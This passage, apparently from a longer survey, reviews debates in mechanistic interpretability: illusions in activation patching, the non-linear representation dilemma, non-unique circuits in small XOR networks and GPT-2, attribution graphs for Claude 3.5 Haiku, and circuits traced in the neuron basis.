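Makelov and colleagues suggest that the same arithmetic explains why Hase and colleagues could edit facts successfully in layers where tracing had found little. Patching an MLP block along one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one change to its weights, which is the kind of change ROME makes. An edit can therefore insert a fact by activating a dormant pathway in a block that never stored it.

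### The reply

Several of the researchers who developed DAS reject the word "illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, apply the recommended check to the three-unit network and find that *h*₃ also fails it, even though *h*₃ plainly carries the signal. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the part of the *h*₃ direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, a loss of 80% of the effect.

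That figure depends on scale. The patching formula assumes a vector of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. Rescaling it to length 1 gives an output of 5 again. But the connected part of the suspicious direction between *h*₁ and *h*₂ points exactly the same way, so that direction passes the check too. Only one direction matters in this network because it has a single output number, so the check cannot tell a real pathway from a dormant one. It can discriminate between directions in GPT-2's MLP blocks, which have hundreds of outputs.

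Wu and colleagues argue more generally that inputs cause a network's activations to vary, and nothing keeps this variation out of the directions that later weights ignore, so a faithful representation will often lie partly in those directions. They call this a fact about the geometry of representations, which interpretability methods ought to find. In the three-unit network, the distinction between real and dormant even depends on the choice of coordinates. One can rotate the hidden layer so that the suspicious direction takes the place of *h*₃, much as *x* − *x* + *x* contains two ways of copying *x*.

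Makelov and colleagues concede this point for the small network, but argue that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components, such as an MLP block and the residual stream. They also find it implausible that almost every MLP block on the path between two communicating heads holds two copies of the signal that cancel each other out.

The two groups also interpret the GPT-2 results differently. Wu and colleagues think that changing 4.2% of answers means the search found nothing. They consider the 46.7% reduction in preference for the right name misleading, because a patch that moves that name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 also removes about half of the preference. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that circuits often spread a signal over several components, and that three components with an effect of this size would change the answer.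 Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to another experiment, in which Makelov's team trained and tested a direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to return the answer of the one source prompt it has seen.

The disagreement matters less for the location of the position signal, since both groups find it in the residual stream after layer 8. Wu and colleagues measured interchange intervention accuracy of about 70% there and 4% in the MLP block. They traced the signal mainly to the layer's attention heads, but every head scored 0% alone, and the two most important, 8.6 and 8.10, stayed below 20% together. These low scores are consistent with the evidence that the heads matter, because the measure counts a patch as a failure if it only weakens the right answer. Whatever one calls the MLP direction, a researcher who relied on its large effect would have located the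 signal in a block that the network can do without, and patching the whole block would have revealed the mistake.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

DAS restricts the map from activations to variables to a rotation, but causal abstraction allows any invertible map. Some networks may well store variables in ways that no rotation can isolate. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the restriction goes, and proved that the test then becomes empty. Under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it:

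1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
2. No two inputs produce the same activation in any layer.
3. From every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into it in order.
5. The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Since every input produces a unique activation, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from its activation and place any variable of any algorithm in chosen coordinates. After the swap, the map only has to return an activation that leads to the required output, and one always exists. The map therefore carries out the algorithm itself, much as an overly powerful probe computes what it is supposed to read from the network.

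The proof shows that such maps exist but not that training would find them, so the team trained some. They used reversible neural networks of various sizes as maps and repeated the task in which a small three-layer network compares two pairs. With rotations, accuracy for the two algorithms that compare one or both pairs first fell sharply in the third layer, as in earlier work. With the more complicated maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer. The earlier evidence for looking in one particular layer therefore depended on restricting the maps to rotations. Even when the three-layer network was untrained, with random weights, the most complicated map reached more than 80% accuracy.

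Untrained language models gave a more extreme result. The team tested Pythia models with between 31 and 410 million parameters on a version of the name task. The algorithm's one variable recorded whether the names came in the order A, B, A, B or A, B, B, A. Only the larger models learn this task, yet the complicated maps reached 100% on models of every size with random weights. The theorem does not cover the untrained models, because they do not solve the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, which begins to learn the task at about training step 3,000, a powerful map scored almost perfectly from the start of training, while the score of a rotation rose roughly in step with the model's ability.

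Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only rotations may miss variables that the network stores in another form, but if they allow any map, they can confirm any algorithm. They could weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity, but researchers who used probes debated the same trade-off for years without settling it. Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case and using rotations where there is reason to think the variables are linear. They admit that they are inclined to trust rotations because the results closely match the model's ability, but they cannot justify this formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so the rotations may also compute a small part of the answer.

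### Triviality arguments

Philosophers faced a similar problem decades before researchers began patching transformers. On an early view of computation, a physical system runs a program if some mapping takes its sequence of physical states to the program's sequence of states. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this view makes the notion of computation trivial. For example, a warming rock that passes through three physical states would count as running a program that goes from state A to B and back to A, because we can map the rock's first and third states to A and its second to B.

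David Chalmers argued in the 1990s that a mapping between a program and a physical system must do more than match one sequence of events. The program's states should have parts, each corresponding to a distinct part of the physical system, and the causal relations among the physical parts should mirror the program's rules, even for circumstances that did not occur. A rock fails this test because its parts would not have changed in the corresponding way if the program's input had been different. Causal abstraction makes a requirement of this kind precise.

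Geiger and colleagues note that the theorem of Sutter and colleagues is a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's, because its maps also satisfy the causal requirements. In their example, a circuit for comparing two pairs of objects checks whether the objects in the first pair are the same, then computes the final answer from all four objects in one step. It never compares the second pair separately. But the objects in the second pair are the same exactly when the first comparison and the final answer agree, so an invertible map can turn the circuit's two variables into those of the obvious algorithm, which compares each pair separately. The interventions also match if the experimenter may rewrite the rule for the final answer, not just set its value. Even so, most people would hesitate to say that this circuit compares the second pair.

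Geiger and colleagues defend causal abstraction in two steps. They first accept much of the result. If the only aim is to explain one fixed pattern of inputs and outputs, they think a map of this kind provides nearly everything needed, since it shows how to control the network in terms of the algorithm's variables, one at a time. Many philosophers hold that a good causal explanation provides this sort of control. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that some of the interventions may be too complicated for anyone to carry out, which would weaken the explanation.

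They then argue that researchers nearly always also want to know what a system will do on inputs nobody has tried. If a child can match pairs of shapes and faces by comparing each pair first, the same algorithm should let the child match pairs of arrows. A gerrymandered map can't support such predictions, because it was built around the inputs already seen. The experiments support this argument. When Sutter and colleagues trained a complicated map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. The alignments with the untrained LLaMA model fell to 0 on new prompts, while those with Alpaca carried over to new bounds, extra text and new answer words.

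This defence also gives a reason to prefer rotations, but it doesn't prove that they suffice. Geiger and colleagues suggest that a map will generalise if it picks out variables in the form the network uses, and that this form is often linear in language models. They knew of no non-linear variable that had been shown to play a causal role in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store symbols non-linearly. The right restriction on maps may also differ between kinds of system, including brains.

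A test by Huang and colleagues supports the idea that locating variables inside a model helps predict its behaviour. Using only linear maps, they located variables in language models and used them to predict whether the models would answer correctly on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as the price game with amounts in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. The variables helped predict the models' behaviour in cases where other methods can fail.

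## A small network in which every circuit can be listed

Wu and colleagues tested four algorithms on Alpaca and found two that fitted well. They could not test every possible algorithm, or every place in the 7-billion-parameter model that might hold an algorithm's variables, so an untested account could fit equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would single out one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense. They trained networks so small that a computer could list and test every candidate explanation.

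### Two routes to an explanation

Méloux and colleagues sort existing research into two strategies. In where-then-what, researchers find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, then work out what its parts compute. Wang and colleagues used this strategy to explain the name task in GPT-2 Small. In what-then-where, researchers start with an algorithm and search the network for a place that matches it, as Wu and colleagues did with Alpaca.

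In the first strategy, a circuit must be faithful, which the researchers score as circuit error. Its interpretation must also have mapping consistency, meaning that the translation from activations to the algorithm's values holds across inputs. For the second strategy, the researchers use interchange intervention accuracy, the measure from the Alpaca study.

The networks were small multi-layer perceptrons, which are stacks of neuron layers without attention. They learned Boolean functions such as XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two input bits is 1. An explanation had to state which logic gates a network implements and where each gate is located.

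In a network trained on XOR, 85 different circuits passed on the first route, and 159 mappings between an algorithm and the network passed on the second. Explanations were not unique at any stage. Several circuits reproduced the behaviour, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms matched the same network under interchange interventions. The problem remained with larger networks, longer training, added noise or training on several tasks at once.

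### Two circuits in one network

A made-up network shows how this can happen. It has two input bits, *a* and *b*, and four hidden neurons, *n*₁ to *n*₄. Its score is *n*₁ + *n*₂ + *n*₃ − 2*n*₄, and it outputs 1 if the score is above 0.5.

| *a*, *b* | *n*₁ = max(0, *a* − *b*) | *n*₂ = max(0, *b* − *a*) | *n*₃ = *a* + *b* | *n*₄ = max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
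| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If an experimenter keeps *n*₁ and *n*₂ and sets the other two to zero, the scores are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and every answer is right. The natural interpretation is "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*". Keeping *n*₃ and *n*₄ instead gives the same scores. The neuron *n*₃ is positive when at least one bit is 1, and *n*₄ is positive when both are, so the interpretation is "at least one, but not both". Both circuits have zero error and a consistent mapping, and they share no neuron.

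Four neurons have 16 subsets, and six of them solve the task perfectly. The smallest are these two pairs, and their scores give no reason to prefer either. Ablating single neurons in the full network doesn't settle the choice either. Only removing *n*₄ causes an error, because *n*₄ cancels the contribution of *n*₃ when both bits are 1. This makes *n*₄ look necessary, but one of the two pairs solves the task without it.

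An interchange intervention on the full network does better. Suppose the input is (1, 0) and the experimenter copies in the value of *n*₃ from the input (0, 0). If "at least one, but not both" were a complete explanation, the answer should change to 0. But the score falls only to 1, because *n*₁ still contributes, so the answer stays 1.

Interchange interventions can also fail to decide between two algorithms. In a smaller network containing only *n*₃ and *n*₄, with the same output weights, the algorithm with two variables, "at least one" and "both", passes every interchange intervention. So does an algorithm with one variable, "the bits differ", if that variable occupies the direction *n*₃ − 2*n*₄. Replacing the activation along that direction with its value on the source input always makes the network give the source input's answer. Restricting the search to rotations does not exclude this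 direction, because a simple rotation of the two neurons' axes produces it. One could reasonably call the second algorithm a coarser description of the first. Some of the non-uniqueness in small networks is probably harmless in this way, though that is harder to argue when two circuits are made of different neurons.

### What remains of the causal claim

In the four-neuron network, *n*₁ and *n*₂ suffice for XOR, and finding a second circuit does not change that. But this evidence does not establish that the network computes XOR by checking for each bit without the other, because it supports a rival explanation equally well.

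*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes this distinction for causal mediation analysis. A component's effect is identifiable because the network and the intervention are fully specified, so the measurement has one right answer. The claim that the component is *the* place where the mechanism sits is not identifiable, because other components may be sufficient on their own.

An engineer who found the first circuit and deleted *n*₁ and *n*₂ to stop the network from computing XOR would see no change in its answers.

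### Adding tests, accepting several accounts, or asking for less

One response is to require more of an explanation than reproducing the output. The simplest case in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is the OR network from the first section, with *A* and *B* both copying one input bit *X*. The circuits {*A*}, {*B*} and {*A*, *B*} all reproduce the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit does not decide between {*A*} and {*B*}, because swapping *A* and *B* leaves the network unchanged, so any rule that treats the nodes alike must rank these two circuits equally. Intervening on the nodes does distinguish the circuits. If the experimenter sets *A* to 1 while *X* is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit {*B*} gives 0. This rules out {*B*}, and the same test on *B* rules out {*A*}, leaving only {*A*, *B*}.

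If at least one candidate explanation is exactly right, adding interventions can only shrink the set that survives, which is a good reason to test more. In this small network, the experimenter knew which interventions would separate the candidates, but in a large network nobody does. Méloux and colleagues also found that several competing explanations could pass interchange interventions, so the strongest test in common use is not enough by itself. They suggest requiring an explanation to pass several complementary tests.

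Researchers could also accept that several explanations are valid, as scientists sometimes do with competing theories, and report the whole set of surviving circuits, much as a statistician reports a confidence interval. This is honest, but a set of 85 circuits is not very informative unless the circuits have something in common.

The last is to judge explanations by whether they let people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues note that uniqueness may not be necessary for either, though it does matter to anyone who expects interpretability to provide understanding. Even on this view the choice of circuit can matter, since two circuits that agree on every input tested may differ on others. On the input (0.5, 0.5), which the network was not trained on, the circuit of *n*₁ and *n*₂ has a score of 0 and outputs 0, while the other circuit has a score of 1 and outputs 1, as the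 full network does. Testing predictions on new inputs can therefore distinguish between circuits that the original tests could not.

### When two interpretations count as the same

Counting explanations requires being able to tell them apart. Because Méloux and colleagues found a many-to-many relation between circuits and algorithms, Sun and Toneva (2026) conclude in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that comparing one circuit with another is ill-defined. They compare families of circuits instead. An implementation of an interpretation is any model that the interpretation correctly describes. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other.

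Nobody can list every implementation of an interpretation in a large model, so Sun and Toneva estimate the overlap without specifying the interpretation.

1. Take two models that do the same task, and make altered versions of each by changing components that are not in its circuit. These changes should leave the interpretation intact.
2. Measure how well a linear transformation can turn the activations of one version into those of another.
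3. Check whether two versions of the same model are closer to each other than to a version of the other model, and repeat many times.

If versions of the same model are closer about half the time, the two models are indistinguishable and the score, called congruity, is 1. If they are always closer, it is 0.

The researchers first tested this on transformers whose methods they already knew. They hand-coded six ways for a transformer to decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, and generated 100 variants of each. Four of the six sort the list and check it, and two count to find duplicates. Variants of the same method had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting methods. On the name task, earlier work had found one circuit shared by GPT-2 models and a different one shared by Pythia models. Average congruity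 was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, although two of the Pythia models resembled GPT-2 models more than expected.

The definition depends on how much detail an interpretation includes. If the interpretation is the full model, only that model implements it, and if it only lists inputs and outputs, every model with the right outputs does. Sun and Toneva accept this and measure how much an interpretation compresses. A more practical problem is that step 1 requires a circuit that has already been found. In the four-neuron network, a researcher who had found *n*₁ and *n*₂ would treat *n*₃ and *n*₄ as free to change, although the network uses them. The method can show that two models probably work alike, which would let researchers study the smaller one, but any mistake in the starting circuit carries over to the result.

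### Larger networks

A large network has far more candidate circuits than one trained on XOR, which suggests that more of them would pass. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* supports this in small networks, where widening the hidden layer significantly increased the number of equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly linked to uniqueness.

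Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence from a language model in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They searched GPT-2 for a circuit that does the name task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across both. With everything else set to zero, each circuit preferred the right name on every prompt. Pairs of circuits for eight other tasks overlapped by 5% to 11%.

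Chen and colleagues' results don't quite support their conclusion that a task has many mechanisms, all active in normal operation. Deleting either circuit from the model cut accuracy to about 46%, no better than guessing, even though more than 90% of the other circuit's connections remained. In the four-neuron network, by contrast, deleting *n*₁ and *n*₂ left a working circuit. Chen and colleagues also intersected the circuits from many searches, and the 11 shared connections alone scored over 90%. The circuits seem to be built around a small common part.

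That common part may not work the way the full model does. The researchers reduced it to three connections, which run from the input through the first MLP block and head 10.7 to the output and scored 86.7%. Wang and colleagues had classified 10.7 as a negative name mover, a head that lowers the score of the right name. With its other inputs set to zero, the head probably attends to every word equally and lowers each name's score once per mention, so the repeated name loses more. This would be a real way to pick "Mary", but it is weak evidence of how the intact model does it.

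Stricter tests leave fewer alternative circuits. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues required circuits to produce either the right name or the full model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6% of their connections under the first criterion and 34% under the second.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that different circuits can perform the same computation. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, and only the rarity of the tokens varied. Circuits from rare and common tokens looked different, but connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The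 method could also detect distinct mechanisms, as the researchers showed with small transformers trained to follow two different rules. They conclude that a search returns one sample from a set of interchangeable circuits.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, disputes the idea that the circuits are interchangeable. He ran circuit searches on GPT-2 Small's name task under 15,840 combinations of published settings, 7,561 of which produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections, and the circuits' agreement in what they did was close to chance (a kappa of 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement). When Mahale converted each circuit into a standard statement about where the behaviour is located and how widely it is spread, the statements differed for 73.2% of pairs. In the most common statement, the behaviour was in early layers, and in the second most common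 it was in late layers.

A third of these circuits had only ten connections, and some settings accepted almost any circuit, so part of the disagreement may come from poor circuits rather than from many good ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) distinguishes non-identifiability, which would persist with unlimited data, from instability that small samples or approximations can cause in a search. Unstable results would be expected if circuits were not unique, but they don't prove that circuits are not unique.

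Listing every candidate avoids this problem. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this inside pretrained language models by considering only 12 neurons at a time. The models answer "Scar" to the question "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" When Yavuz copied in the activations of 12 chosen neurons from a question about who the main character is, the preferred answer changed to "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons, and repeated this for other two-step questions. Among the questions where copying all 12 activations changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone for 3 of 10 in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

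These rival subsets were more common when the model was less sure. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the right answer led by less than 4 logits, and for 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data, and the two groups contain different questions, which may differ in other ways. But the pattern is plausible, since a few neurons are enough to overturn a small lead, and a group of 12 can contain several such sets.

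## Concept features and neurons as the parts of a mechanism

Yavuz could test every subset because he had decided in advance that the parts were single neurons. Wang and colleagues had chosen attention heads, and Meng and colleagues had mostly worked with layers. This choice limits the result, because a search for a circuit can only return combinations of the parts it starts with.

Heads and layers are often too coarse to serve as the parts of a mechanism. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circuit Tracing* that these components do many unrelated jobs on different texts. Patching a whole MLP layer may show that it matters to the answer "Austin", but not which of its many computations made the difference. The team, at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, therefore works with features. These are finer parts that a second network has to learn. The other option is to use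 the model's own neurons. Most researchers gave up on neurons some years ago, and since October 2026 they have been arguing about whether that was a mistake.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The case against treating neurons as the parts of a mechanism began with polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction across many neurons. The directions overlap, but this does little harm as long as few features are present at once.

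In a made-up example, two neurons represent three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart: A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). We read a feature's strength by multiplying each neuron's activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, adding the two products, and replacing any negative result with zero.

| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
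|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Two neurons can represent three features, A, B and C, without error if no two of them ever occur together. When A and B occur together, each reads as half its true strength. One of the neurons changes whenever any of the three features is present, so no single label would describe it, and patching it would disturb all three.

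If networks work this way, researchers have to recover the directions before they can test them. The standard tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts an activation vector *x* into a much longer list of feature strengths *f*, then rebuilds *x* as a weighted sum of the features' directions. The training loss penalises both inaccurate rebuilding and the use of many features at once, so most entries of *f* are zero on any given token. In the example above, a good autoencoder would turn two neurons into three features. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

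### Replacing the MLP layers

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in the network. It doesn't show how one feature produces another, because an MLP block full of polysemantic neurons lies between them. A transcoder instead learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input through sparse features, so it can replace the block.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If *x* is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the strengths of that layer's features are

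*a*(ℓ) = JumpReLU(*W*enc(ℓ) *x*(ℓ))

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The predicted MLP output at layer ℓ adds up the contributions of all features up to that layer:

predicted output(ℓ) = Σ *W*dec(ℓ′→ℓ) *a*(ℓ′), for ℓ′ from 1 to ℓ

As with an autoencoder, training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty for active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, has 30 million features. About 235 are active at each token, and the average reconstruction error is 21.7%. A transcoder for an 18-layer research model has 10 million features, of which 88 are active on average, and its error is about 11.5%.

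Swapping the transcoder in for all the MLP blocks gives a replacement model. On a varied set of prompts, the replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time. The test left out prompts that the original got wrong, as well as the easiest ones, which the original answered with more than 80% confidence. This result is impressive for a substitute that has to get through every layer without a serious error, but the two models still disagreed half the time.

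To explain one answer to one prompt, the team therefore builds a more exact substitute.

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record everything.
2. Put the transcoder's features in place of the MLP blocks. At every layer and token, add an error node, a correction equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction.
3. Hold the attention patterns, which are the shares of attention each head gives to each token, at their recorded values. Do the same with the divisors that rescale the residual stream.
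4. Calculate how much each feature adds to the input of every later feature and to the logits, then discard the connections that contribute little.

The result of the last step is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens, the error nodes and the possible answers. Because step 3 removes every nonlinearity between features except their thresholds, the graph needs only one number for each connection:

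contribution of *s* to *t* = (strength of *s*) × (weight from *s* to *t*)

Suppose that a feature for saying "Austin" has a threshold of 2.5. A "Texas" feature with strength 4 and weight 0.5 contributes 2, a feature for saying a capital contributes 3, and an error node contributes −1. The total is 4, so the "Austin" feature is active. Without the "Texas" feature the total is 2, and without the capital feature it is 1. Both are below the threshold, so the "Austin" feature needs both inputs. This is the AND gate from the first section, built from concept features instead of attention heads.

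Real graphs are much larger. Discarding weak connections cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain. The researchers then group nodes with related meanings by hand into "supernodes".

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Or it could have memorised a similar sentence, in which case no part of it would need to represent Texas.

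The attribution graph contained both a multi-step route and a shortcut. In the multi-step route, features for Dallas fed features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" fed features that lead the model to say a capital. Both branches then fed features for saying "Austin".

To test this in the original model, the researchers set each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal strength. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "Austin" features but left the "say a capital" features largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features but not the Texas features. Suppressing the "say a capital" features led the model to complete the sentence with something other than a capital. The researchers had fixed the labels and groups before they saw these results, so it is harder to argue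 that they chose them to fit.

In the most persuasive test, the team swapped one state's features for another's. They first built a second graph for the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. California features replaced the Texas ones in this graph, and the answer was "Sacramento". The team then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California features. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

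This resembles an interchange intervention, since the two-step account predicts the new answer in advance. But Wu and colleagues copied activations from one run of Alpaca into another, while here the researchers chose how strongly to suppress and activate the features. Swaps to places other than US states also worked, but some needed a stronger intervention. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such places fit less naturally into the mechanism the prompt had set up. A stronger intervention is also weaker evidence, because it might produce the answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. The California swap is cleaner evidence that Haiku represents the state and uses it to choose the city, but it doesn't measure how much of the original "Austin" came through the shortcut.

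In another example, Haiku was asked for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the second line began. The researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green" at each token in turn, and the final word changed only when they did this at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined, so planning may be only one of the ways the model writes verse.

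The team chose examples where the method succeeded. They estimate that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs captured a small fraction of what the model was doing.

### Testing a graph in the original model

An attribution graph describes the substitute model rather than Claude itself. The substitute built for a single prompt would give exactly the same answer as Claude however bad the transcoder was, because the error nodes make up any difference. Two systems can also give the same answer to every input but compute it differently, as the two XOR circuits did. A graph is therefore a hypothesis about Claude until someone tests it by intervening on the model.

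Some of the interventions test less than they appear to. Lindsey and colleagues apply a change over a range of layers and hold the MLP outputs in that range fixed, apart from the change itself. This guarantees that features inside the range respond as the graph predicts. Only the later layers and the final answer can differ from its predictions, so they put most weight on the answer. They also typically try several layers for each intervention and report the one with the largest effect, so the reported effect sizes are somewhat inflated.

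Ameisen and colleagues also ablated features in the original model and compared the effects on other features with the influences shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are a fairly good guide to which connections matter. They then made the same change in the substitute and in the original and compared the effects layer by layer. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew substantially with each further layer. A short chain of features in a graph is therefore more trustworthy than a long one.

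The cross-layer design makes this worse in one respect. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features in the first layer. The result is much easier to read, and the average path through a graph fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But if the original model builds up "Copenhagen" over several layers, the graph wrongly places the whole computation in the first layer.

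Attention is a larger gap. Because the method holds the attention patterns fixed, a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the heads moved it. In a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that a head attended there because "Aunt" came before it. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced "B" to a feature on the correct option without showing how the model identified 1945 as correct. The same problem would arise with the name task in GPT-2 Small. The S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend, so a graph of this kind would show "Mary" being copied but not the step that excluded "John".

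Graphs also omit inactive features, though an answer can depend on a feature being inactive. In Haiku, features for familiar people suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model invents facts about someone, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" features stayed off, but the graph omits them by default. Error nodes can also make parts of a graph uninterpretable. When a request for malware used scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and the team could not trace the source of the model's refusal.

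A deeper difficulty with treating features as the parts of a mechanism is that the transcoder's size partly determines what they are. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Each feature that promotes "during" covered only some of the contexts, and larger transcoders had narrower features. General features can also miss cases that a more specific feature covers, so that one represents US cities except New York and Los Angeles. Grouping features by hand gets around this for a single prompt, but it leaves open whether "Texas" is a part of Haiku or a category the researchers supplied.

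### Features in networks with random weights

Researchers often judge sparse autoencoders by averages over many features, such as how accurately the features rebuild the activations and how well a language model can predict from a short description when each feature will be active. A control experiment undermines these averages by showing that sparse autoencoders trained on randomly initialised networks, which have learned nothing, can get scores similar to those of sparse autoencoders trained on trained networks.

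One possible reason autoencoders find recognisable features in random networks is that text already contains many more concepts than a network has dimensions, with only a few present at a time, and a random network largely preserves this structure. The features would then describe real patterns in the text, but not anything the network had learned to compute. Some features of trained networks clearly do come from learned computation, but the averages often can't show whether a particular autoencoder has found them.

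This objection applies to a list of plausible feature labels with good average scores. It doesn't apply to the swap from Texas to California, because a random network doesn't produce a right answer that the swap could redirect. Wu and colleagues used the same sort of control when they tried their search on an untrained LLaMA, and it would be reasonable to expect this control for any method that learns its own parts.

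### Circuits made of neurons

If the features are partly a product of the tool, it matters how well circuits can be traced without it. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits using a model's own neurons and found that these circuits could be as small and as faithful as those made of sparse autoencoder features.

They attribute the poor reputation of neurons partly to earlier comparisons that used the numbers in an MLP block's output vector instead of the neuron activations from which the block computes them. Each neuron has its own nonlinear function, so there is reason to expect it to line up with something meaningful, while each number in the output mixes many neurons. Circuits made of neurons were about one-hundredth the size of circuits made of the output numbers.

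The test task was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt, such as "The parents", had a partner that differed in number, "The parent", and the score was the logit difference between "are" and "is". Arora and colleagues ranked neurons by an estimate of their effect calculated from gradients, kept the highest, and set the rest to their average activations. They measured faithfulness as

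(score with only the circuit − score with everything ablated) / (full model's score − score with everything ablated)

A perfect circuit scores 1. To measure completeness, they applied the same formula after ablating the circuit and leaving everything else alone, where the ideal score is 0. At first, neurons still did somewhat worse than autoencoder features. After the researchers switched to a better way of estimating effects, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures, on sentences they hadn't used to choose the neurons.

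The second measure helps with a problem seen in the small XOR networks, where deleting one circuit left another that did the same job. If deleting 200 neurons removes the model's preference for the right verb, the remaining neurons probably don't include another circuit that produces that preference. This result doesn't rule out other circuits that share neurons with the deleted one, though.

The team then repeated the Dallas experiment with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions. Tracing identified 257 neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into the same six groups as in Haiku: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, say a capital, and say Austin. Multiplying a group's activations by a number between −4 and 4 changed the model's top prediction for every group except "state". Suppressing the Texas neurons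 made the model name the capitals of other states.

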